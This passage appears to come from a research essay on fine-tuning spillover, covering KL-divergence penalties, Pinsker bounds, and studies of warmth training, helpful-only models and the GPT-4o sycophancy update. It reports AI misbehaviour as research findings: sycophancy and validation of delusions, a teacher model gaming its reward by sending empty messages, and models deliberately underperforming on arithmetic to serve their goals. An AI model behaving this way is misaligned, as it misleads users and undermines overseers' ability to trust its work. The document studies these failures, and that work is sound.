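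Their theorem depends on which directions the parameters move in. For each input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output on $x$ responds to a small change in each parameter. The derivatives at the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions, the tangent space $T_S$, and each step of gradient descent starts out as a combination of these directions. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ measures how strongly they affect some other population of inputs $D$:

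$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v \in T_S,\ \|v\| = 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\|J_x v\|^2.$$

If $\gamma$ is above zero, every direction that training can take changes the outputs on $D$. The theorem then gives a lower limit on the spillover:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\|f_{\hat\theta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2 \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

Here $f_{\theta_0}$ and $f_{\hat\theta}$ are the model before and after fine-tuning, and $r_0$ is the gap between the original model's outputs and the targets on the training examples. $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a parameter step of length one can change the outputs on those examples, and $c$ is a constant.

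To close a gap of size $\|r_0\|$, the parameters have to move by at least about $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$. Nearly all of that movement lies in the tangent space, where each unit changes the outputs on $D$ by at least $\gamma$ on average. Multiplying this minimum distance by $\gamma$ gives the lower bound on the change in outputs.

In the three-parameter illustration, with the two other inputs equally likely, $\gamma^2 = 1/3$, $\|r_0\| = 1$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2 = 3$. The squared term is $1/9$ and the actual spillover is $1/18$, so the bound holds with equality when $c = 1/2$. This spillover occurs even though the model has a spare parameter that would have avoided it. The theorem describes the solution that gradient descent reaches and doesn't rule out a harmless alternative.

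This also explains why keeping the parameters close to their original values is not enough. In the illustration, the harmful update, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, was the smallest, and the harmless update, $(0,0,1)$, was longer. A low learning rate or a penalty on parameter movement can shorten an update without changing its direction. Awasthi and colleagues tested such a penalty on a small network with one attention layer, fine-tuned on 100 examples. The parameters moved much less, but spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large.

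The same small network, fine-tuned on 32 examples, showed average spillover of about 0.006 when the training inputs and the other inputs shared none of their underlying directions, and 0.149 when they shared all of them. Distance between the inputs was a poor predictor of spillover, which grew when the researchers moved the other inputs further from the training inputs.

The theorem relies on assumptions that fine-tuned language models often break. The training set must be small compared with the number of parameters, and the bound weakens with every example added because $\gamma$ is a minimum over the directions training could take. The proof uses squared error, whereas language models train on log-probabilities. It also requires training that fits the examples completely and updates small enough to keep the derivatives $J_x$ roughly constant. The theorem therefore gives no definite number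 for a hospital that trains on 50,000 clinical notes. Awasthi and colleagues offer the result as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples produces broadly harmful behaviour, but they say this needs testing on real language models.

Even when the overlap is zero at the start, it may not stay that way. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* follows the path of the parameters after training for a short time $t$:

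$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the start and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose $g$ has no component in the directions on which some behaviour depends. The first term then leaves the behaviour alone, but $Hg$ can still point into those directions. If it does, the drift grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of the drift, so twice as much training does sixteen times as much damage. This applies only early in training, and the researchers found it too expensive to calculate $Hg$ for real models.

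A simpler score measures how much of the finished update lies in directions that matter for safety. With full fine-tuning, it separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm. The relationship between the score and the damage was unclear with low-rank adapters.

Another way to avoid spillover would be to find the parameters responsible for safety and train only the others. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports a search for such a region of parameter space, which found none that belonged to safety alone. The greatest overlap was between updates that make a model useful and updates that make it harmful, although the researchers had expected it to be between updates that make a model safe and updates that make it unsafe. Protecting every unlisted property this way looks even less promising, since nobody would know which parameters to leave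 untrained.

A divergence penalty can change the direction of the update. Each training step now includes gradients from the prompts on which the penalty compares the two models, so the parameters are free to leave the tangent space of the task. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, write out how this differs from a penalty on parameter movement. For a small change $u$ in the parameters, the average KL divergence is approximately

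$$\tfrac12\,u^\top F u,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's answers to the chosen prompts are to each direction in parameter space. A penalty on parameter movement replaces $F$ with the identity matrix and treats all directions alike. The KL penalty costs a lot in directions that alter the answers and almost nothing in directions that don't. That is how the penalty found the spare parameter in the illustration.

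A divergence penalty on a narrow set of prompts has the same weakness as a short list of named behaviours, because it barely penalises a direction that changes only the answers to other prompts. If the two-parameter model had a penalty on $(1,0)$ alone, the best update would be $(0,1)$, as when the developer listed refusal.

### One limit on every property

Let $A$ be any set of possible answers to a prompt, such as all the answers that refuse. Pinsker's inequality limits how far the probability of $A$ can change:

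$$\big|\pi_\theta(A \mid x) - \pi_{\theta_0}(A \mid x)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)}.$$

If the divergence on a prompt is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the probability of a refusal on that prompt can rise or fall by at most ten percentage points. The same limit applies to the probability that the answer agrees with a false date, runs to more than 300 words or expresses some doubt. It also applies to properties that nobody has thought of, because the proof does not depend on what $A$ means.

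The proof, which *ThinkSafe* (2026) sets out in full, sorts all the answers into two groups, those in $A$ and the rest. Let $a$ be the probability of $A$ under the new model and $b$ its probability under the reference model. Ignoring the differences within each group can only lower the divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\ge\; 2(a-b)^2.$$

The last step follows from calculus, and rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality. For the user who believes that the Second World War ended in 1944, the rate of corrections fell from 90% to 60%, a divergence of 0.31 nats. At that divergence, the inequality allows a change of up to 39 percentage points, and the actual change was 30.

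The result also holds for averages. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies it to the rate of harmful answers over many prompts, and Latif and colleagues apply it to any judge's score between 0 and 1. If the average divergence over a set of prompts is 0.02 nats, the average score on those prompts can't change by more than 0.1.

This means a developer can still use tests of the reference model to learn something about the new one. Suppose testers found that the reference model gave a harmful answer to 2% of a set of prompts, and the average divergence on that set is 0.02 nats. The new model's rate can be at most 12% by Pinsker's inequality, and at most about 5.4% by the two-group formula in the middle of the proof, which is tighter for rare behaviour. If somebody invents a test of flattery next year, they can run it on the reference model with the same prompts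 and get a limit on how often the fine-tuned model could have been flattering users all along, which a named constraint can't provide.

The total variation distance between the two models is the largest value, over all sets $A$, of the left-hand side of Pinsker's inequality. If that distance were capped directly at 0.1, 10% of a model's answers could still be ones that the reference model would never give. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimiser under such a cap raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, which is dangerous if the reward is slightly wrong. A KL limit rules out any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, because giving such an answer even once in a million times would make the divergence infinite.

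### How small the divergence has to be

The 0.02 nats in these examples is the divergence for the whole answer, but developers usually monitor divergence per token. The total for an answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this rule to track how small differences build up over long responses. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a probability to change by up to $\sqrt{2/2} = 1$. This limit rules nothing out, since no probability can change by more than 1. A sharper inequality for large divergences lowers it only to 0.93. To guarantee that the probability of any property of a 200-token answer stays within ten percentage points of its original value, the average would have to be no more than 0.0001 nats per token.

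Some training runs keep the divergence low and still don't get near this. Latif and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to try to make a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, safer. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but the answers were roughly 750 tokens long, so the total could reach 1.4 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, that allows the rate of unsafe responses to change by up to 84 percentage points. The measured rate went from 15.44% to 15.25%. The bound was too loose to predict such a small change, and strictly speaking it didn't apply, because the model had a safety instruction in its prompt during training but not during the test. Latif and colleagues note that a low divergence with the instruction doesn't limit how the model behaves without it.

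Divergence can also appear low because of where in the response it is measured. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the divergence between a trained model and its original averaged 0.0064 nats at the first token of the response. The original model almost always opens with the same marker to start its reasoning, so the two models had very little room to differ there. With reasoning switched off, the average at the first token of the reply was 1.35 nats, or 1.02 when the researchers shortened long prompts at the other end.

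Cohen and colleagues argue that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. They trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it according to how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the total divergence at 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens, which is less than 0.08 nats per token. The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to respond with silence too, which the scoring program rated as neutral. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation has gone quiet, the original model also predicts more silence. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the cap, the divergence per token fell, but empty messages were at least as common as before. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher in 88.7% of comparisons.

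Even a small total divergence can allow a large relative increase in rare behaviour, and when that behaviour does serious harm, the relative increase matters more than the absolute one. Raising a behaviour from 0.1% of answers to 1% adds only about 0.014 nats, and at 0.02 nats it could reach roughly 1.2%. That change is far below the ten-point limit given by Pinsker's inequality, but a product that handles a million conversations a day would go from 1,000 cases to about 12,000.

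With the usual order of the KL divergence, a model can lose a behaviour altogether and incur little penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this order does not penalise a model for failing to produce answers that the reference model would have given. If 2% of the reference model's answers are "I don't know", and the new model never gives that answer but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.98)$, or about 0.02 nats. Swapping the two models would make it infinite. A developer who cares about rare but valuable behaviour, such as a warning about a drug interaction, has good reason to use the swapped order, or both orders.

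A small average change across prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. An average of 0.02 nats can result from a change of 2 nats on 1% of the prompts and no change on the rest. A 2-nat change is enough to cut the rate at which a model corrects a false date from 90% to 5%. If users with mistaken beliefs send about 1% of the prompts, the average could stay at 0.02 nats while the model agreed with nearly all of them. A developer can reduce this risk by checking the highest values as well as the mean, or by setting a separate limit for each prompt, as Hounie and colleagues did for refusal.

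All these calculations start from a known divergence, but a penalty doesn't set the divergence in advance, because a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty. Cohen and colleagues found that once their teacher discovered a rewarding enough strategy, a fixed penalty made no difference. A penalty strong enough to stop that strategy kept the teacher from learning anything, so they used a cap instead.

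The problem is worst when a scoring program occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that KL penalties do not mitigate "heavy-tailed" errors, where overestimates become rarer too slowly as they get larger. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and a faulty program scores it at 10,000 points. Raising the answer's frequency to 0.3% adds 30 points to the average reward but only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence.

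### What a nat measures

KL divergence measures how easily someone could distinguish the two models by their answers, which has little to do with how much a difference matters. The table gives the KL divergence for several changes, with the new model as the first argument.

| Change from the reference model to the new model | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| A behaviour rises from 0.1% to 1% of answers | 0.014 |
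| A behaviour in 2% of answers disappears | 0.02 |
| Corrections of a false date fall from 90% to 60% | 0.31 |
| Refusals of a harmless question fall from 30% to 1% | 0.31 |
| The answer to a yes/no question reverses, from 90% "yes" to 10% | 1.76 |
| Each token of a 200-token answer shifts slightly in style, by 0.02 nats | 4.0 |

Reversing the answer to a factual question incurs less than half the penalty of a slight change of style throughout a long reply, because the reversal takes place at one token while the penalty for the style change adds up over 200.

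This is a problem for the bank that wants short, formal letters. If its house style takes 4 nats, the bank has to allow at least 4, which is more than twice what reversing an answer takes. A penalty strict enough to prevent reversals would also stop the model from learning to write the letters. A named constraint could instead limit only the token that decides between "yes" and "no".

The penalty can still be useful when its guarantee is empty. Pinsker's inequality describes the worst change that a given divergence allows, and ordinary training has no general tendency to produce that worst case. Training on the bank's letters pushes the model to become more formal, but it probably doesn't push the model to reverse its answers to factual questions. Any such reversal is likely to be spillover, which doesn't improve performance on the task. A penalty that compares the models on factual questions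 will push against the reversal at every step, and training on the task may do little to oppose the penalty. Experiments are needed to determine whether the penalty is strong enough at settings that still let the model learn.

### Keeping the reference model's faults

The penalty treats the reference model as the standard, and reference models have faults. Lambert gives examples from well-known assistants. A Llama 2 chat model declined to explain how to kill a Linux process because it would not give advice on harming "any other living being". An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model so sycophantic that it encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Fine-tuning either model with a perfect divergence penalty would have preserved its fault.

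The penalty applies equally to repairing a fault and causing one. In the table, cutting refusals of a harmless question from 30% to 1% incurs a penalty of 0.31 nats, the same as the loss of corrections about 1944. Latif and colleagues make the same point about limits on how far a model's parameters move. Such a limit restricts improvement as well as deterioration, so they call it a statement about closeness to the starting model, "not a safety certificate".

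Defenders can reply, often correctly, that developers usually choose a reference model because it is good, and that known faults are easier to live with than new ones. But the theory sometimes relies on a stronger assumption. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves that the loss of an alignment skill equals the KL divergence on that skill's prompts, with the reference model first in the formula. The proof assumes that the reference model already gives every answer with exactly the ideal probability. If it doesn't, some of the divergence could be improvement.

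Staying close to an imperfect model also doesn't guarantee staying close to the behaviour its developers intended. Cohen and colleagues show that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. On a map, two towns that are each a mile from a third can't be more than two miles apart. With KL, the new model and the ideal can both be close to the reference model while the divergence of the new model from the ideal is infinite. This happens if, for example, the ideal assistant never helps with a certain crime and the reference model helps once in a thousand times. A new model that helps at the same rate as the reference has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the ideal. A new model that helps ten times as often diverges from the reference by only 0.014 nats.

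Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference as a remedy. It would combine a set of models, each a plausible account of how a trusted person behaves, by giving every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the set includes an accurate model of the trusted person, a system that stays within a given divergence of the cautious reference is guaranteed to stay within the same divergence of that person. The lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system would ask a human for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to calculate such a reference for a real language model.

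A developer can correct the reference model before freezing it, or leave the affected prompts out of the penalty so the model can change there. Lambert warns that heavily trained assistants can be hard to change afterwards, and often recommends starting again from the base model, which means repeating the alignment training as well. Leaving prompts out takes less work, but the developer must know which ones to leave out. If nobody has noticed that a model flatters its users, it will go on doing so, because flattery that matches the reference model adds no divergence to penalise.

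## Whether sycophancy and character change while refusal holds

Many developers now train their models to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to write more warmly. The warm models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users who were wrong, but they refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a test of refusal alone would not have detected the change.

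### Training for warmth

The researchers started from a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users donated. They sorted these by type, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice, and sampled the types equally to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 model replies. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in a warmer style. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to keep every fact unchanged, but write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and validate the user's feelings.

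Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o each trained on the rewritten replies for two epochs. The original and warm versions then answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative), plus 125 questions on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama-70b replied that it was glad the user had reached out and that many products sometimes contain it.

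The researchers also added a sentence or two to the same questions to test the effect of users revealing something about themselves. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on the same prompts.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A remark about how much the answer matters | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
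| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the false-belief condition, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that it is probably London. Only some of the 11 extra points are sycophancy in the strict sense. The warm models already made about 7 points more errors without any hint from the user, so the false belief accounts for roughly 4. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, since the averages are lower.)

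Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed about the same, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Refusal rates on AdvBench were similar before and after fine-tuning. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most useful control, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations to be direct and emotionally neutral, then trained three of the models on them. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't in itself make models less accurate, and the warm models' extra errors probably come from warmth or something that accompanies it in the warm replies. The comparison is imperfect for GPT-4o because its cold version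 needed a lower learning rate to train stably.

### How well refusal held

A model that refuses AdvBench's plain requests can still comply with harmful requests under other conditions. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote chats from the same public collection by the same procedure and trained four small models on them. On two of the four, the warm version complied with more harmful instructions than the original. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, an existing collection of sympathetic conversations, increased compliance more. Qwen2.5-7B went from complying with 40% of the harmful instructions to 75%, and Mistral-7B went from 60% to 88%.

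Cheung and Yang trained their models much more intensively than Ibrahim and colleagues, with a learning rate twenty times as high and up to five epochs. They also counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases, so a warm model that refused in kinder, less familiar words would have been counted as harmful. This makes it hard to say how much refusal was lost, but it would be unwise to assume that warmth training always preserves it.

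The damage also depended on details of the data that a developer could easily overlook. In another version, Cheung and Yang made the users in the training chats blunt and sceptical, and had the model answer warmly while calming things down. All four models became warmer than the originals and complied with fewer harmful instructions, so two developers who both train for "warmth" could get opposite side effects.

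Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, measured sycophancy and refusal in the same models. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. Before training, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into thousands of simpler features, to find a direction in each model's hidden states associated with sycophancy. In some runs they added this direction to the hidden states throughout training and removed it afterwards. Because the sycophantic signal is already supplied, training should need to build less of it into the model's parameters. Subtracting the direction during training should have the opposite effect, and at moderate strengths it did.

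This let them change sycophancy while keeping the training examples the same. In the largest model, adding the direction cut the share of sycophantic answers by 53.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while refusal of harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusal by 7.1. When the researchers subtracted the direction, sycophancy rose substantially in all three models, but refusal didn't change in one, rose slightly in another and fell modestly in the third. Some link between the two behaviours would have been unsurprising, because one of the seven kinds of conversation they had used to find the direction consisted of harmful requests. Even so, a developer who saw only the refusal scores could not have told which of these models were sycophantic.

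Wang and colleagues then added a few sentences of emotional pressure to the same harmful requests. The user might praise the model, or call a refusal a betrayal, and then ask it to answer directly. Compared with the base models, ordinary sycophantic training reduced refusal under this pressure by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. Refusal is evidently more than one behaviour, and a constraint that uses only plain requests may not protect refusal under emotional pressure, which sycophantic training weakens.

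### Character training

Developers often train several traits at once, which is known as character training. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) measures what happens to the traits they leave out. It covers eleven versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained to follow a different constitution. Each constitution is a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements describing a trait such as humour, remorse or sarcasm. The training used pairs of answers and taught Qwen to prefer the answer from a stronger model that was given the constitution over its own.

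The researchers scored every version against all eleven constitutions with EigenBench, a method in which models judge each other. Two models respond to a moral dilemma, and a third, which doesn't know who wrote what, picks the response that better fits the constitution. A statistical model turns these choices into a matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the share of trust that judge $i$ places in model $j$. The scores $t$ solve

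$$t = tT,$$

so a model scores well if the models that themselves score well favour it. The researchers convert the scores to the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in $t$.

Training towards a constitution raised the score on that constitution by 156 Elo points on average, but it also changed other scores. Every version except the one trained for goodness scored lower on goodness than the original Qwen, including the version trained to be loving. The researchers suggest that Qwen's developers had already trained it to score about as high as it could on goodness, so almost any further change lowered the score. Training for sarcasm raised the misalignment score by 140 points, while training for misalignment raised it by 115.

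That last result would be alarming, but the judges may have misread the answers. In one dilemma, an AI system that runs a city's traffic can hide its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic model's answer, reproduced in the study, begins by saying that nothing says "ethical governance" like becoming a secret traffic dictator. This reads as mockery of the idea of hiding. Judges that match such answers against a list of malicious traits could easily mistake irony for malice. The researchers also acknowledge that EigenBench assumes the models that best fit a constitution are its best judges, which is doubtful when the constitution describes misalignment. When they prompted the original model with the sarcasm constitution instead of training on it, the link with misalignment disappeared. They say the judges read those answers as a performance.

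The general fall in goodness is harder to explain away, since it followed ten different kinds of training. But the researchers tested only one small model on one set of dilemmas, and they didn't measure refusal. Their results show that training one trait can shift others, but not that refusal would have stayed the same.

### Removing refusal on purpose

Some researchers need models that refuse nothing, known as helpful-only models, for example to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examines five existing helpful-only models, three of them versions of Anthropic's Claude, and finds that losing refusal often went along with other changes. Four of the five supported users who expressed delusions. Two often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given. Most still helped with harmful requests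 when instructed to refuse, although they could follow other instructions.

The developers of these models hadn't published their training methods, so the researchers trained their own versions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve the models' skills. The same problems appeared, including sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. Helpful-only models were also often less caring. If a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, the original models almost always offered sympathy, whereas the helpful-only ones often just answered the question.

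Protecting refusal does not necessarily protect these other traits. In the warmth study, sycophancy rose even though refusal on AdvBench held. When refusal is damaged, though, the damage may well spread to other behaviour.

The researchers then tried to repair their models with a longer list of desired behaviours. They wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant and trained the models on questions about it. They also trained some versions on synthetic documents describing the intended character. This reduced misalignment and regret, and the models became better at obeying instructions to refuse. However, they still often validated delusions, which part of the training was meant to stop. The versions trained on documents also became more likely to deliberately do badly on arithmetic when told that a good score would hinder their goals. The researchers list as a limitation that they had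 to specify desired behaviours individually, because these "do not come 'for free'" with a general description. They add that training an ordinary assistant also involves a long list.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy that a developer's tests missed began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on whether users had given answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

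Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking help with direct harm. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

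OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. A few reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update. After complaints and other signs of trouble, it changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began fully restoring the previous version the next day.

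OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative. Other changes included an optional early testing phase for users, more weight for hands-on testing and a promise to announce even subtle updates. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), it had already promised evaluations to help find issues beyond sycophancy.

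The case shows that tests can look good while an untested trait gets worse. OpenAI hasn't published refusal rates from before and after the update, so we can't tell whether refusal was affected. The update was also made to a commercial product and was far bigger than a typical fine-tuning job.

### Whether sycophancy belonged on the list

A defender of named constraints can reply that sycophancy was foreseeable. Researchers had been publishing on it since at least 2023. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI lacked only a test, and it added one after seeing the damage. The trait that Ibrahim and colleagues found is just as easy to test, since they only had to append wrong answers to existing questions.

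This is a good reply to the claim that sycophancy can't be listed, and GPT-4o is weak evidence that the important traits are impossible to name. But OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had no test for it, so a list of the behaviours it tested would have left out a trait its staff knew about.

One test also may not be enough. The warmth study measures agreement with false answers, while Wang and colleagues measure excessive flattery and validation. The updated GPT-4o encouraged impulsive decisions, and most of the helpful-only models went along with delusions. A model could correct every wrong answer about capital cities and still encourage an angry user to send an email on impulse.

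Sycophancy has also persisted even though researchers know about it. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers about the climate after the user pushed back. According to Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, researchers at Stanford found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappear, on average 16 months after a paper first describes them, but that three have grown worse, including agreeing with the user. These findings don't prove that a constraint on sycophancy would fail during fine-tuning, because the models may never have had one, but they do suggest that publishing papers about a trait isn't enough to get it fixed.

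The testers' unease is a more serious problem for the list, because they noticed a difference before anyone had named it or had a test to confirm it. A divergence penalty can also detect a change that nobody has named, so it would probably have detected this one on prompts from angry or mistaken users.

However, a high divergence wouldn't have shown how much of the change was flattery and how much was improvement. OpenAI set aside a warning from its own experts because users liked the model, and it might have set aside a high divergence for the same reason. A divergence penalty during training would at least have limited the change without anyone having to decide whether to heed a warning.

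In a later episode, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. Probably nobody would have put this trait on a list of behaviours to constrain, and no failing evaluation revealed it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit mostly to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which creature metaphors had earned unusually high rewards. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions, and the habit then spread to other modes.

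A habit of mentioning goblins is harmless, but the same kind of accident could spread a harmful one. A divergence penalty might not have caught the goblin habit at first. If goblins had originally appeared in one answer in a thousand, a 175% rise would add only about 0.001 nats to an answer's divergence. People eventually noticed the habit because it became hard to miss.

### Refusal held without a constraint

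The warmth study comes closest to testing whether a named-behaviour constraint leaves other traits unprotected, but it contained no constraint. Refusal stayed about the same during ordinary fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues had given it some informal protection by sampling refusals as often as each other type of conversation, so that the models wouldn't learn to stop refusing. Nobody trained a version without those examples, so we don't know whether they made a difference.

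The missing constraint matters less than it seems in one respect. Under the pointwise limits of Hounie and colleagues, an example that stays within its limit soon has no influence on training. If refusal had stayed within its limits throughout the warmth training, adding those limits would have changed very little, and the model would have become about as sycophantic as it did. This argument doesn't apply to SafeGrad or ProCon's warm-up, which affect the model even when refusal is intact. It also doesn't apply to training that erodes refusal, which these methods were built to handle.

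No published experiment seems to have applied an active constraint on refusal or honesty and then measured the traits the constraint didn't cover. Cheung and Yang's recipe would be a good place to start, since their heavier training seemed to reduce refusal in some models. One group of models would train on the warm replies with no guard, a second with a constraint on refusal, and a third with a divergence penalty on general prompts. The researchers would then test all three groups for agreement with false beliefs, support for delusions and refusal under emotional pressure, with scoring that recognises a politely worded refusal.

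The researchers would need to compare the groups at the same level of warmth. Otherwise a guard could appear to prevent sycophancy just by slowing all learning. They would also have to check that the refusal constraint had affected training, because if it hadn't, the experiment would only repeat the warmth study.

In the two-parameter model, holding refusal fixed doubled the change in an unrelated behaviour but cut the change in a closely related one by two thirds. The experiment would show which case sycophancy is closer to. If the constrained models were at least as sycophantic as the unguarded ones, a developer would have to list sycophancy separately or use a broader guard. If they were clearly less sycophantic, a short list would also protect some behaviours it doesn't name.

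A developer could also constrain honesty by holding accuracy fixed on plain factual questions. That would address the 7-point rise in the warm models' errors when the user gave no hint. It might not stop them from agreeing that the capital of France is London, because a model that answers a plain question correctly can still give a wrong answer when the user wants it.

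## Whether confidence stays accurate on prompts outside the test set

A constraint that holds accuracy fixed on factual questions also lets a model's confidence change. After fine-tuning, a model might give the same answers as before, right and wrong, but sound much surer of all of them. Anyone who uses its confidence to decide which answers to check would then check too few.

In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that training on one subject can change calibration on others, sometimes for the better. A divergence penalty should limit these changes, but it can also keep confidence at its old level after accuracy has changed.

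### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

$N$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 100 questions.

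| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13. Suppose that before fine-tuning the model gave the same 100 answers, but with an average confidence of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 in these three groups. Its ECE would have been zero. It got 68 answers right both times, so an honesty constraint that checks only whether answers are true would not detect a change.

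A limit on log-probabilities, like the one Entesari and Fazlyab use for safe answers, would restrict some of the change in confidence. It limits only how far the probability of the correct answer can fall, so it doesn't stop the model from becoming more confident on questions it gets right. On questions the model gets wrong, extra confidence in the wrong answer can lower the probability of the correct one, and the limit could then apply.

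A low ECE isn't enough to make a model useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained a model for calibration alone and found that it drifted towards random guessing. On four-option questions, it was right 25% of the time and its ECE was close to zero.

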